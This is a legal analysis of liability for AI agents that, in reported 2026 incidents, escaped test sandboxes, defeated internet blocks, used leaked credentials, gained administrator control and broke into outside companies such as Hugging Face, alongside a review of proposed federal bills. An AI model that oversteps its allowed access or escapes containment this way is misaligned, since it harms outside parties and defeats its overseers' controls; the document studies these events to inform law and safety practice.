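Foreseeability matters twice in a negligence case. A judge considers it in deciding whether the defendant had a duty, and a jury considers it in deciding whether the defendant was careless and whether that carelessness was a proximate cause of the harm. It is usually enough that a reasonable company would have expected this general kind of harm, and the defendant need not have been able to predict the exact sequence of events.

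OpenAI's technical report contains a good deal that a plaintiff could use:

- On 8 May an agent in training tried to get around the block on internet access, and failed.
- By 26 May other agents had succeeded. Around that time an internal team observed internet access that the rules did not allow. The same month, agents used leaked login tokens belonging to Hugging Face users.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity that responders traced to a hacking test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
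- On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the routes it knew of, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July.
- On 8 July agents reached the internet again, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face.

OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. In its defense, it would argue that the agents used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp the significance of the earlier activity. The first argument has some force, but the second is weaker because the law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. The judge would tell jurors to assess the decision to resume testing by what OpenAI knew on 7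 July, but jurors who know what happened next may find it hard to believe that nobody foresaw it.

The case against Anthropic over the April break-in is less clear. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test machines had internet access, and no comparable incident was public at the time. But misconfiguring a network is an ordinary mistake, and the danger of making it with a model ordered to attack whatever it finds is obvious. In September Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to "recklessness" in its models, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. It said it had described milder forms of this behavior in earlier system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's testing. Anthropic was describing its models' behavior, not admitting that anyone at the company was reckless in the legal sense. But the statement would help a plaintiff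 show that Anthropic had some warning.

The defense that the harm was unforeseeable gets weaker with each disclosure. Muncaster (2026) reported in August that OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" to the world. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised its clients that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern but showed that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". Anthropic's test model submitted 19 of the 20 visa applications in August, after the company had published its own account of models acting on real systems. Filling in a public form is very different from breaking into a database, but Anthropic could hardly argue by then that no one could have foreseen a test model reaching an outsider.

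### What does reasonable care in testing require?

No statute or settled industry standard lays down how to contain a hacking agent, so a court would fall back on general principles. One well-known formulation comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that checking a test network costs $50,000, and that skipping the check leaves a 10 percent chance of a $1 million break-in. The expected loss is $100,000, so a company that skips the check is negligent. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but they weigh the same considerations.

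Anthropic has listed precautions that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet before a test, watching the logs during the test, and reviewing transcripts more thoroughly. It also thought Claude probably would not have gone online at all if the prompt had explained which systems were off limits. These precautions all seem inexpensive compared with the harm of a break-in at an outside company.

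A network check protects every run that uses the environment, so its cost should be compared with the expected harm from the whole series of tests. By that measure, the risk was substantial, though a defendant might argue that the probability was tiny because only six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, went bad.

OpenAI's position differs because its environment did have controls, and the agents defeated them. It has since tightened its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity", which suggests that the burden of better containment was slower research. OpenAI can also argue that the tests benefit the public, since a developer has to know how dangerous a model is before releasing it. A court would probably give that benefit weight, but it is a better justification for running the tests at all than for running them on 7 July without first finding out how far the agents had got.

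Neither company could use its competitors' failures as a defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm that a radio would have warned them about, although few tugs carried radios. He reasoned that an entire industry can lag behind what ordinary prudence requires.

Irregular's role complicates the cases against Anthropic and Google. A company is not ordinarily liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, although there are exceptions for especially dangerous work. Kerns reports that the Google test was apparently misconfigured, so Google could argue that Irregular is the proper defendant. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular and said that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That statement is about its internal reviews, and Anthropic could still argue in court that Irregular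 should pay a share. In either case, a victim would be wise to sue both Irregular and the AI company.

### Proving causation from the developer's records

Before outsiders can sue, they have to find out that they were harmed and by whom. Even Hugging Face, an AI company with a capable security team, could not identify the model behind its breach after detecting the intrusion and reconstructing it from more than 17,000 recorded events. The connection to OpenAI emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and the two companies compared their findings. The two organizations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing for up to three months, and probably still wouldn't know if Anthropic had not told them. The Record noted that the Hugging Face breach had already raised questions about what a company must disclose when its AI system causes unintended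 harm.

A victim who knows the defendant can find much of the other information it needs in the company's publications. A party's own statements are generally admissible against it, and OpenAI's technical report describes dates, systems and decisions in more detail than most plaintiffs see before filing. Hugging Face also published a 23-page account, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI, the likely defendant, contributed to that account. This makes the account harder for OpenAI to dispute, but it also means that OpenAI helped write the victim's version of events.

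To learn more than the companies have published, a plaintiff depends on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents from the other. The most useful documents would be the complete transcripts, which record the model's written reasoning and every action it took. OpenAI has kept the prototype in restricted storage, and Anthropic arranged for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to see all its transcripts, so the evidence exists, but the companies may resist handing it over. OpenAI said that its response involved outside lawyers and experts hired to assist those lawyers, including the security firm CrowdStrike. Companies often organize investigations this way so that they can claim legal privilege over the findings. Privilege would not cover the underlying logs, and the claim can fail even for an expert's report. In 2020, a federal court ordered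 the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

Another rule of evidence bars plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, because lawmakers did not want to discourage people from making them. A plaintiff therefore could not use the fact that OpenAI later rebuilt its test environment to prove that the company was careless in July. The plaintiff would need other evidence of what was wrong with the old environment.

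With the records in hand, actual causation is fairly simple to show, because the break-in would not have happened without the test. The defendant's better argument is that other people were at fault too. Claude got into its targets with basic techniques, exploiting weak passwords and systems that required no login. OpenAI's agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, along with weaknesses in Hugging Face's own software, which the company has since fixed. In California, a victim's own carelessness reduces the damages in proportion to its share of the fault, and in a few other states it can defeat the claim altogether.

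### Recovering a purely financial loss

A plaintiff could prove all of this and still lose under the economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence claims for financial loss unless it follows from an injury or property damage. Nobody was physically hurt in these incidents, and the victims' costs were mostly staff time, forensic consultants, rebuilt systems and perhaps lost business.

The California Supreme Court applied the rule strictly in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A leak from a gas storage site had driven thousands of people from their homes for months, and nearby shops lost their customers. The court refused to let the businesses recover their lost income, mainly because it saw no sensible way to limit who could sue. If the shops could, so could their suppliers, and the suppliers' suppliers. The rule has an exception for plaintiffs in a special relationship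 with the defendant, such as a restaurant that has to close because the contractor hired to renovate it is late. A company that a test agent picked out by accident would struggle to show such a relationship.

Hugging Face's best argument would be that it suffered property damage. It had to rebuild compromised machines, which is somewhat like repairing a vandalized building. Copying data is harder to call damage, because the owner still has the original, and courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property for this purpose. A plaintiff can also point out that endless liability is less of a worry here than in the gas leak, because the agents broke into an identifiable set of systems with few owners.

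Outsiders probably cannot recover the time and money they spent dealing with these incidents. If Gemini took nothing from the three companies whose systems it entered, their loss is the cost of confirming that. The State Department spent some time on 20 applications that it did not process. The Philadelphia police may have sent officers after a false lead, but in many states a public body cannot recover the cost of ordinary public services from whoever made them necessary. The federal hacking statute, by contrast, expressly counts the cost of responding to an intrusion and restoring data as a loss, so it would help these victims if they could meet its intent requirement.

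### Can the common law adapt?

The Hugging Face breach gives some support to Ohm's confidence in the common law. A court could decide a negligence suit over the breach using existing concepts. The developer started the dangerous activity, had warnings, and recorded what happened, so the court would not need to decide whether an AI agent has intentions or can commit a tort.

The opposing view is stronger when nobody was careless. If OpenAI had received no warnings before July and had contained its agents as well as anybody knew how, Hugging Face would have suffered the same intrusion but had no negligence claim. Weil's warning that an agent might do serious harm with no one liable applies to this situation and to many cases involving customers' agents, where the user gave an innocent instruction and the developer took reasonable care. The bills differ mainly on whether the law should make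 somebody pay even then. Legal experts also told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the federal government to use against the companies, although that concerns public enforcement more than private suits.

Waiting for the courts also poses a practical problem, because common law changes only when a case reaches a ruling, and few of the 2026 victims have much reason to sue. Hugging Face does business with OpenAI, and Delangue publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. The companies that Anthropic's and Google's models entered remain unnamed, and a lawsuit would reveal to their customers that an AI agent had got in with a weak password. For many of them, the legal fees may also exceed the loss they could recover.

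## The CLAIM Act draft on harm caused by AI agents

Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act draft addresses cases where an AI agent harms an outsider although nobody was careless, the situation that negligence law handles worst. She released it on 7 October 2026, a week after Hawley's hearing and a day before Anthropic told the State Department about its test model's visa applications.

The title of Trahan's press release and the summaries in news reports establish the draft's aim and the outline of its liability standard. But these paraphrases would fit several quite different statutes, and a court would apply the exact words of the statute.

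### Which systems and which developers

The heading of the press release, as carried by Targeted News Service, promises to hold AI developers accountable for harms "caused by their agents". Wu also described the draft in Semafor as a bill about agents. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* referred more broadly to people harmed by "emerging artificial intelligence systems". The press release is the better evidence because it came from Trahan's office.

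If the draft covers only agents, whether it would help people like the Raines depends on how it defines an agent. A chatbot that only talks is not an agent in the usual sense, but ChatGPT can also search the web and run code. A definition based on what a system can do might therefore cover everything ChatGPT does, including a conversation about suicide, while one based on what the system did in the particular case would exclude that conversation.

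The word "their" is also ambiguous. If a travel company builds a booking agent on a model from OpenAI, and the agent corrupts a hotel's reservation system, either company could be the developer under the bill, because OpenAI developed the model and the travel company developed the agent. With an open model that somebody else has altered, the original developer may not know the agent exists. The ambiguity matters much less for the Hugging Face breach, where OpenAI had built the models and was running the agents itself.

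### Who could sue, and over what

Wu reported that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. If a statute gave them a direct cause of action, they would not have to argue over whether the developer owed them a duty.

It is unclear whether users would get the same right. Law360's phrase, "those harmed", would include a customer whose own agent emptied his bank account. If the bill covered only third parties, he would have only existing tort law and his contract with the supplier to rely on.

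It is also unclear what an agent would have to do before its developer became liable. The press release refers to harms, while the bill's full name, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, refers to misconduct. If one agent bought the last forty tickets to a concert for its user, and another got them by hacking the ticket seller, both would leave other fans without tickets, but only the hacking would be wrongful if a person did it. A statute based on harm alone would need to exclude losses from ordinary competition, or leave courts to do so, while one based on misconduct would need a test for what counts as misconduct by software. The name is weak evidence that the bill would require misconduct, because Trahan's office may have picked the word to complete the acronym.

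### What the injured person would have to prove

According to Stanciuc, the draft would make developers responsible for harm "even if they took reasonable care". If this is accurate, developers could be liable without having been negligent or reckless. In a suit over the Hugging Face breach, for example, the parties would no longer need to argue over whether OpenAI should have resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

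Several kinds of rule can make a careful company liable, and they differ in what the injured person has to prove. Suppose a business tells an AI agent to delete old files from its cloud storage, and the agent deletes a supplier's files from a shared folder.

Under pure strict liability, the kind that applies to the keeper of a tiger, the supplier would have to prove that the agent deleted the files and that the loss caused damage. It would not matter whether the agent had made an understandable mistake.

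A form of vicarious liability would make the developer liable for the agent's conduct, roughly as an employer is liable for an employee's. The supplier would have to show that a person who did the same thing would have committed a tort. If somebody had mislabeled the files as the business's own, a careful clerk might have deleted them too, and the claim would fail. Congress would also have to tell courts to judge the agent's conduct as if the agent had legal duties.

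Under a product liability rule, liability would depend on whether the agent was defective. The supplier might argue that a safer design would have required confirmation before the agent deleted another company's files. Many states judge design defects by a test close to negligence, so this rule would help the supplier less than the term "strict liability" suggests.

Stanciuc's sentence is compatible with all of these. The vicarious reading is a little awkward when a customer runs the agent, because whoever directs a worker normally answers for them. In this example the business directs the work, but Stanciuc describes a rule that makes developers responsible. Congress could still write such a rule, and it would directly close the gap that Weil described.

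Under any of these rules, victims would still have to prove causation, and outsiders often need the developer's records to do so. A bill could help by requiring companies to keep and disclose logs, or by presuming causation when they fail to. Stanciuc mentions neither measure. Without one like them, a stricter standard would not help a victim who never learns whose agent broke in.

### Defenses

The hardest question about defenses is who is liable when a user deliberately causes the harm. If a criminal tells an agent to break into a hospital's network and it obeys, the developer might argue that only the criminal should pay. That argument would fail under a bill that makes developers liable for any harm their agents cause. Under a bill limited to agents that exceed their instructions, the hospital would have to sue the criminal or prove that the developer's safeguards were negligent. In a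 December essay, Trahan wrote of an agent acting on its own, which fits the narrower version. But she was describing voters' worries, and the draft may not contain similar language.

Many cases will fall in between. The man in Australia whose agent allegedly hacked a booking system chose the goal but not the method, so a defense for "user misuse" would need to specify whether misuse depends on the goal or the method.

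Many states reduce damages when the victim was careless, for example by using a weak password, even if the defendant is strictly liable. A federal bill could do the same, leave the matter to state law, or bar the defense.

A defense for following industry practice would be harder to reconcile with Stanciuc's account, because it would bring back the question of whether the developer was careful. A safe harbor could have much the same effect if developers could qualify by passing an audit.

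### Damages and the deployer's share

Law360 reported that the draft is meant to help people sue developers "for damages". However, the economic loss rule can prevent organizations like those that AI agents broke into in 2026 from recovering their investigation and repair costs, under strict liability as well as negligence. Unless the bill overrides that rule, a company in Hugging Face's position might easily establish liability but recover little.

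Congress could solve this by listing the cost of responding to an intrusion as a recoverable loss, as it did in the federal hacking statute. The bill's definition of harm may matter as much to these victims as its standard of liability. The definition would matter less to people with physical injuries, since tort law already compensates them.

Deployers further complicate the question of who is liable. Eastland points out that developers and deployers both shape a model's behavior, and that Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines are already deploying agents. If an airline gives a rebooking agent far more access than it needs, and the agent wipes out $1 million of a hotel chain's bookings, the airline seems at least partly to blame.

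Suppose a jury puts the airline's share at 70 percent. Under joint and several liability, the hotel chain could collect the whole $1 million from the developer, which would have to recover $700,000 from the airline. If each company were liable only for its own share, the developer would pay $300,000 and the hotel chain would have to collect the rest from the airline. The difference becomes serious when one company is bankrupt and can't pay its share, because the other company bears the loss under joint and several liability, while the victim bears it under separate liability.

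Developers could also try to shift the cost by contract, for example by requiring the airline to reimburse them for any claim over the agent. The hotel chain could still collect from the developer, but the airline would ultimately pay, and the developer would have less financial reason to make the agent safer. A bill meant to change developers' behavior would probably have to limit such terms.

### State law

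A federal right to sue could add to state tort claims or replace them. Wu's description fits the first option better, since an additional claim can only help an injured person. A federal claim that replaced state law could still make many suits easier if it removed the need to prove carelessness. But it would hurt anyone whose loss state law covered but the federal definition of harm did not.

Trahan's record on preemption is mixed. In her December essay she condemned repeated Republican attempts to block state AI laws, though her examples were safety and transparency laws, not tort law. But the Great American AI Act, an earlier discussion draft she wrote with Obernolte, would have displaced some state law. According to a press release on Capitol Releases, the two sponsors narrowed the preemption provisions when they turned parts of the draft into the FRONTIER Act.

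### Support, criticism and possible changes

Ohm called for strict liability at Hawley's hearing before Trahan published the draft, so its central idea already had at least some academic support. He was not commenting on her text, and a supporter of strict liability could still object to how a bill defines agents or divides responsibility with deployers. Weil's warning is not an endorsement of the draft either.

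Trahan can change the text freely before the new Congress meets. In November, Grubar committed her to pursuing liability legislation, but not to the October wording. She and Obernolte spent seven weeks reworking the Great American AI Act draft in response to comments, and she is now revising the FRONTIER Act again after months of further feedback. If she treats the CLAIM Act the same way, the bill she introduces in 2027 could differ from the draft on basic points such as who counts as a developer and whether it preserves state claims.

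## The Hawley-Murphy bill on hacking by AI agents

The AI Agent Accountability Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, is narrower than Trahan's plan. It would cover only hacking, but it would impose criminal penalties as well as civil liability. Hawley outlined the bill on 29 September 2026, the day before he chaired a Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents. He and Murphy announced it on 1 October in a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

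The senators have probably not formally introduced the bill yet, because it appears to have no number or public text. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced it. A day later, LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they had announced plans to do so, and the press release also refers to an announcement. The difference matters little in practice, because the senators would have to introduce the bill again in January.

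### What the hacking law requires now

The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main federal law against hacking. The CFAA's central offenses require someone to intentionally access a computer without authorization or beyond the access they have. An employee who guesses a colleague's password to read the payroll commits a crime, but not one who opens it by accident after clicking the wrong link. Under Justice Department guidance, prosecutors should be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

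People can be convicted under the CFAA even if their software does more damage than they intended. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that spread much faster than he expected and disabled computers across the country. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991). It held that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorized access, but didn't have to prove he intended the damage. OpenAI's position in the Hugging Face breach is different, because nobody at the company appears to have intended the break-in.

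A company can also commit a crime through its employees. If an OpenAI engineer had broken into Hugging Face to get the test answers for the company, prosecutors could have attributed the engineer's intent to OpenAI. An AI agent is not an employee, and the law does not recognize it as having an intent that prosecutors could attribute to its developer. Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor, told the senators that the published reports on the breach would read "like a criminal indictment" if they replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee".

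Leonard Bailey, who once ran the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for these hacks under the current law. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that no prosecutor had filed criminal charges over the OpenAI incidents by mid-October, although California's attorney general had begun an inquiry.

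Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks the intent requirement is becoming easier to meet. He argues that only the first company whose agents hacked an outsider could claim not to have known that they might, and that after several incidents a further one is at least "knowing". This stretches the statute, because knowing about a risk is not enough under the CFAA. Past incidents are much better evidence that a company knew about a risk than that it intended or knew about a particular hack. Similarly, a trucking company with a thousand trucks knows that some of them will crash this year, but it does not intend any particular crash or know about it as it happens.

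The intent requirement is easy to meet when a person uses an agent to hack on purpose. Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos told the senators about an AI model that guided an attacker into a water utility's control network and tried more than 2,800 logins. The attacker is guilty under current law, just as if he had used an ordinary hacking tool.

### What the bill would change

Roll Call reported that Hawley's outline would make AI companies civilly liable for reckless design and users civilly liable for reckless deployment. The bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes, though for those users this mostly confirms existing law.

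葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a report for the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media that draws on foreign news coverage, describes the provisions in more detail. The tests in that account apply to criminal as well as civil liability, and they differ from Hawley's outline:

| | A developer is liable if | A user or operator is liable if |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA today | it intended the unauthorized access | they intended the unauthorized access |
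| Hawley's outline, per Roll Call | it designed the agent recklessly | they deployed the agent recklessly |
| Provisions, per 葉 | it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking, and knew or should have known that the agent could hack | they knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss |

The test for developers, as 葉 describes it, is much closer to negligence than to recklessness. "Should have known" refers to what a careful company would have realized, so a developer could be liable for a danger it never noticed. The leading developers measure their models' hacking ability and publish the results, so they could hardly deny knowing about the danger. Their liability would then depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable, as in an ordinary negligence suit. Congress rarely makes carelessness a crime, but the Clean Water Act has criminal penalties for negligent pollution.

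The operator test is odd as worded, because it applies "recklessly" to software. The senators may instead have meant an operator who knowingly runs an agent and recklessly causes damage with it. This would resemble an existing CFAA offense, which punishes someone who intentionally breaks into a computer and recklessly causes damage there. 葉 was paraphrasing English-language coverage in Chinese, so the wording is weak evidence of what the bill provides. The difference between a reckless developer and one that "should have known" is harder to attribute to translation.

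Neither account includes a definition of recklessness. The CFAA uses the word without defining it, and if the bill does the same, courts would probably apply the usual criminal-law meaning, which requires conscious disregard of a risk. In a letter with 16 questions for OpenAI, Hawley called the test that led to the Hugging Face breach reckless, along with the company's reported failure to take protective steps once it discovered the incident, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

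It is also unclear who counts as an operator. Hawley spoke of users, while the press release refers to operators and developers. If a travel company offers customers an AI booking agent, the company runs the agent and the customer gives it instructions, so either could be the operator.

### Connecting the agent's act to a human decision

Under any of these versions, the agent would still have to access a computer without authorization. But a court would examine the state of mind of a person or company when they made an earlier decision, such as releasing the agent, connecting it to the internet or continuing a test, even if nobody decided that the agent should break in.

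In the Hugging Face case, the obvious decision to examine is OpenAI's choice to resume hacking tests on 7 July despite the earlier warnings. A prosecutor would argue that OpenAI knew the risk and went ahead. OpenAI would reply that it had not disregarded the risk, because it had tried to fix the problem first. A jury could reasonably accept either argument.

Anthropic's April break-in would be harder to call reckless, because Anthropic did not know that the test machines were online. But it did know that its model could hack, and a jury might find that reasonable safeguards would have included checking the network connection. Anthropic could therefore be liable under the developer test that 葉 describes but not under Hawley's outline.

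Even with a recklessness standard, a case against a company could fail if no single person there knew enough. OpenAI could point out that its leaders did not grasp the warnings its staff had seen. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what a bank's employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge. Other courts have been reluctant to go that far, and combining what employees knew does not show that anyone consciously disregarded a risk.

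The problem is worse for charges against individuals. Murphy wants executives as well as companies to face punishment, possibly including prison. An executive who approved a test without hearing about the warnings would not have been reckless.

In other cases nobody is reckless. If the Australian gym customer had no reason to expect his agent to hack the booking system, and the developer had taken sensible precautions, the gym would have no claim under Hawley's outline. Trahan's draft would apparently make the developer liable despite those precautions.

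The bill also leaves out harm that does not involve hacking. An agent that deletes a supplier's files from a shared folder probably has not hacked anything if its user had permission to change them. The visa applications that Anthropic's test model submitted through a public form probably would not count as hacking either.

Bailey told Johnson that amending the CFAA might not help, because laws of this kind are supposed to be "technology neutral". A special rule for agents could make a company liable when an AI agent escapes from its test network but not when an ordinary self-copying program escapes and causes the same damage. Congress could avoid this by applying the rule to all software that acts without step-by-step instructions, but it would then cover far more companies than the senators seem to have in mind.

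### Who could sue, and for what

According to 葉, the bill would let the US attorney general and state attorneys general act against developers and operators. The Chinese verb 葉 uses can mean either bringing criminal charges or filing a civil suit. Federal prosecutors can already bring charges under the CFAA. State attorneys general normally cannot prosecute federal crimes, so the bill more likely lets them file civil suits, as several other federal statutes do.

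Victims may be able to sue as well. The CFAA already lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue the violator, usually only if the losses reach $5,000 within a year. If the bill makes reckless design a violation, victims could sue under this provision unless the senators exclude them. For example, if an agent entered a company's servers and took nothing, but the company spent $40,000 on forensic consultants, it could recover the money by proving that the developer was reckless, and the economic loss rule would not bar the claim.

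One sentence in the CFAA bars civil suits under the act for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. A claim for reckless design would probably still be allowed, since recklessness is more than negligence. But a claim that a developer should have known better, and failed to install reasonable safeguards, looks much like the kind of suit the sentence excludes. If the senators adopt that test and want victims to be able to sue under it, they will probably have to change this sentence too.

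At the hearing, Ohm suggested amending the CFAA to let consumers sue developers and deployers for damages and losses when an agent commits a cyberattack, LaCasse reported. An express right to sue would remove much of the uncertainty, but the senators have not said publicly that they adopted Ohm's proposal.

### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley argued for the bill at a hearing of the Homeland Security subcommittee he chairs. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI* (2026) lists five witnesses, none from an AI company: Ohm, Gaudette and the heads of three organizations that study AI risks.

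Hawley argued that an agent is a product, and that people who make a product recklessly should be held responsible for serious damage, such as an agent shutting down a bank or crashing a hospital's emergency room. He also accused AI executives of admitting that their technology was out of control while denying responsibility for it and asking for an exemption from antitrust law. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, summarized his position as a call for product-liability standards. Those standards would be stricter than his bill's outline, because a person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer knew of the risk.

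Hawley and some Democrats pushed for civil and criminal liability, and Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* described the push as bipartisan, but most of the other Republicans on the subcommittee had different priorities. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed staying ahead of China, according to Roll Call. Ashley Moody of Florida asked about fraud, harm to children and the reporting of incidents.

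The worry about China is a weaker objection to this bill than to most AI regulation. A recklessness rule does not require developers to get a license or delay a release, and a developer that takes known risks seriously should rarely be liable. But the possibility of prison could make researchers hesitate to run the hacking tests that reveal what a model can do. American courts would also have trouble enforcing the law against a Chinese developer, so someone in the United States who runs a Chinese open model may be the only available defendant.

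Democrats mainly wanted mandatory safety standards to prevent hacking, whereas liability applies only after someone has been harmed. A day after AI executives signed voluntary commitments at the White House, Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that Congress could not rely on such commitments. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut promoted a different bill, which he sponsors with Hawley, to have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems. Ruben Gallego of Arizona objected that companies have no duty to report rogue models and that no universal "kill switch" exists.

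Some of the witnesses' proposals would also make the Hawley-Murphy bill easier to enforce. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, wants developers to preserve agents' written reasoning, because it could show what a company's staff had seen before an incident. He also warned that within 12 months models might start using language that humans cannot understand, which would make these records much less useful as evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project called for developers to disclose their incident logs to third parties.

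Hawley said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined his invitation to appear. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had received the invitation only on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing. The spokesperson also said the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks and wanted federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". In that reply, the spokesperson did not address whether OpenAI should be liable for what its agents do.

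### Prospects in a Democratic Congress

When Democrats take over the Senate in January, Hawley will lose the chairmanship that let him call this hearing, and Murphy will join the majority. The change may help the bill, because Democrats will still need Republican votes to pass most legislation, and Hawley is a Republican who already wants AI companies to face prosecution.

There is some evidence that senators of both parties will accept criminal penalties for AI companies. On 30 April 2026 the Judiciary Committee, which would normally handle an amendment to the CFAA, unanimously approved a Hawley bill with such penalties, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026). The bill covers chatbots that engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves. But protecting children is an easier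 cause than protecting companies' servers, and committee approval does not guarantee a full Senate vote. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders in mid-September for a vote on their own AI bill.

Democratic leaders will decide which bills get time on the Senate floor, and Democrats have competing plans. The top Democrat on the Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks in October, according to Law360. Trahan's draft also competes with the Hawley-Murphy bill, since it covers more kinds of harm and puts less of a burden on victims. Democrats could combine the criminal penalties in the Hawley-Murphy bill with the civil claim in Trahan's draft, but Hawley might not support the result.

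President Trump has rejected new AI safeguards but has also said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand, Eastland reported. If Bailey is right about the CFAA, prosecutors would need a change in the law to act when an agent hacks without anybody's instructions. The senators' bill would extend a law that the Justice Department already enforces, which gives them an argument that supporters of a new regulatory agency lack.

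## The AI LEAD Act and product liability for AI systems

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025, a year before Hawley and Murphy announced their bill on hacking. It is the most complete federal scheme for AI liability with a Democratic sponsor. The official text, U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025), runs from definitions to the deadline for suing, so it settles many questions that summaries of Trahan's draft leave open.

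The AI LEAD Act would let people harmed by an AI system sue its developer in federal court under product liability law. The bill cites the deaths of teenagers who used chatbots as a reason to act, but it would also apply to a program that wrongly rejects loan applicants.

Much of the AI LEAD Act's wording comes from existing law. Its tests for design and warnings follow, nearly word for word, a 1998 restatement of product liability by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers. In *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the law firm Leake & Andersson traces part of the bill to a model act by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators. The borrowed wording gives courts decades of cases to work from, although those cases are mostly about physical products such as ladders and lawnmowers.

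### What counts as a product

The bill treats every AI system as a "covered product". It defines an AI system as any software, data system, application, tool or utility that can make or facilitate predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions toward a given objective, and that uses machine learning, statistical or symbolic models, or "other algorithmic or computational methods". The last phrase excludes almost nothing, because all software uses computational methods. The definition therefore covers both ChatGPT and a spreadsheet that forecasts sales. It also covers AI built into something else, and Hooper Lundy's *Durbin, Hawley Join to Introduce Products Liability Cause of Action Bill* notes that this includes systems in health care settings.

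The AI LEAD Act defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, whether for their own use or someone else's. The bill has no exemption for small companies, hobbyists or people who publish open models.

Under the bill, plaintiffs like Megan Garcia would no longer have to argue that a chatbot app is a product. They might still face a free-speech defense, even though one of the bill's findings is that it sets rules for product liability "without implicating expressive speech". The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), reads the bill as also ruling out immunity under Section 230. The bill never mentions Section 230, so this reading is an inference from the word "product".

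The AI LEAD Act defines harm unusually broadly. The definition covers physical injury and property damage, as product liability normally does, and also financial injury, damage to reputation, mental anguish, and "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Including financial injury matters most for AI agents, because the economic loss rule often prevents victims from recovering financial losses from software failures.

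### Four claims against a developer

A person suing a developer would have to prove one of four claims by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not.

To win a **defective design** claim, the claimant has to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care over the design and that this failure was a proximate cause of the harm. The claimant also has to show that, when the developer sold or distributed the system, a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and that the system was not reasonably safe without it.

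The bill lets claimants avoid these requirements in some cases. They need not show an alternative design if the product's design was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson note that the bill does not define this term. The American Law Institute's example is a toy gun whose hard pellets can injure children. If people buy it because it can hurt, a safer version would not be the same toy. An app made to produce fake nude pictures of real people might be the AI equivalent.

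A court could also infer a defect that no one has identified, if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely due to other causes. This inference would suit Anat Lior's example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. Jamie Lanphear, a product liability lawyer at Reed Smith, doubts that the approach would work well for AI models. In a 2025 critique of the bill, she points out that a large model's output depends on its training data, its guardrails, where it runs and what the user typed, so it is hard to call any outcome ordinary.

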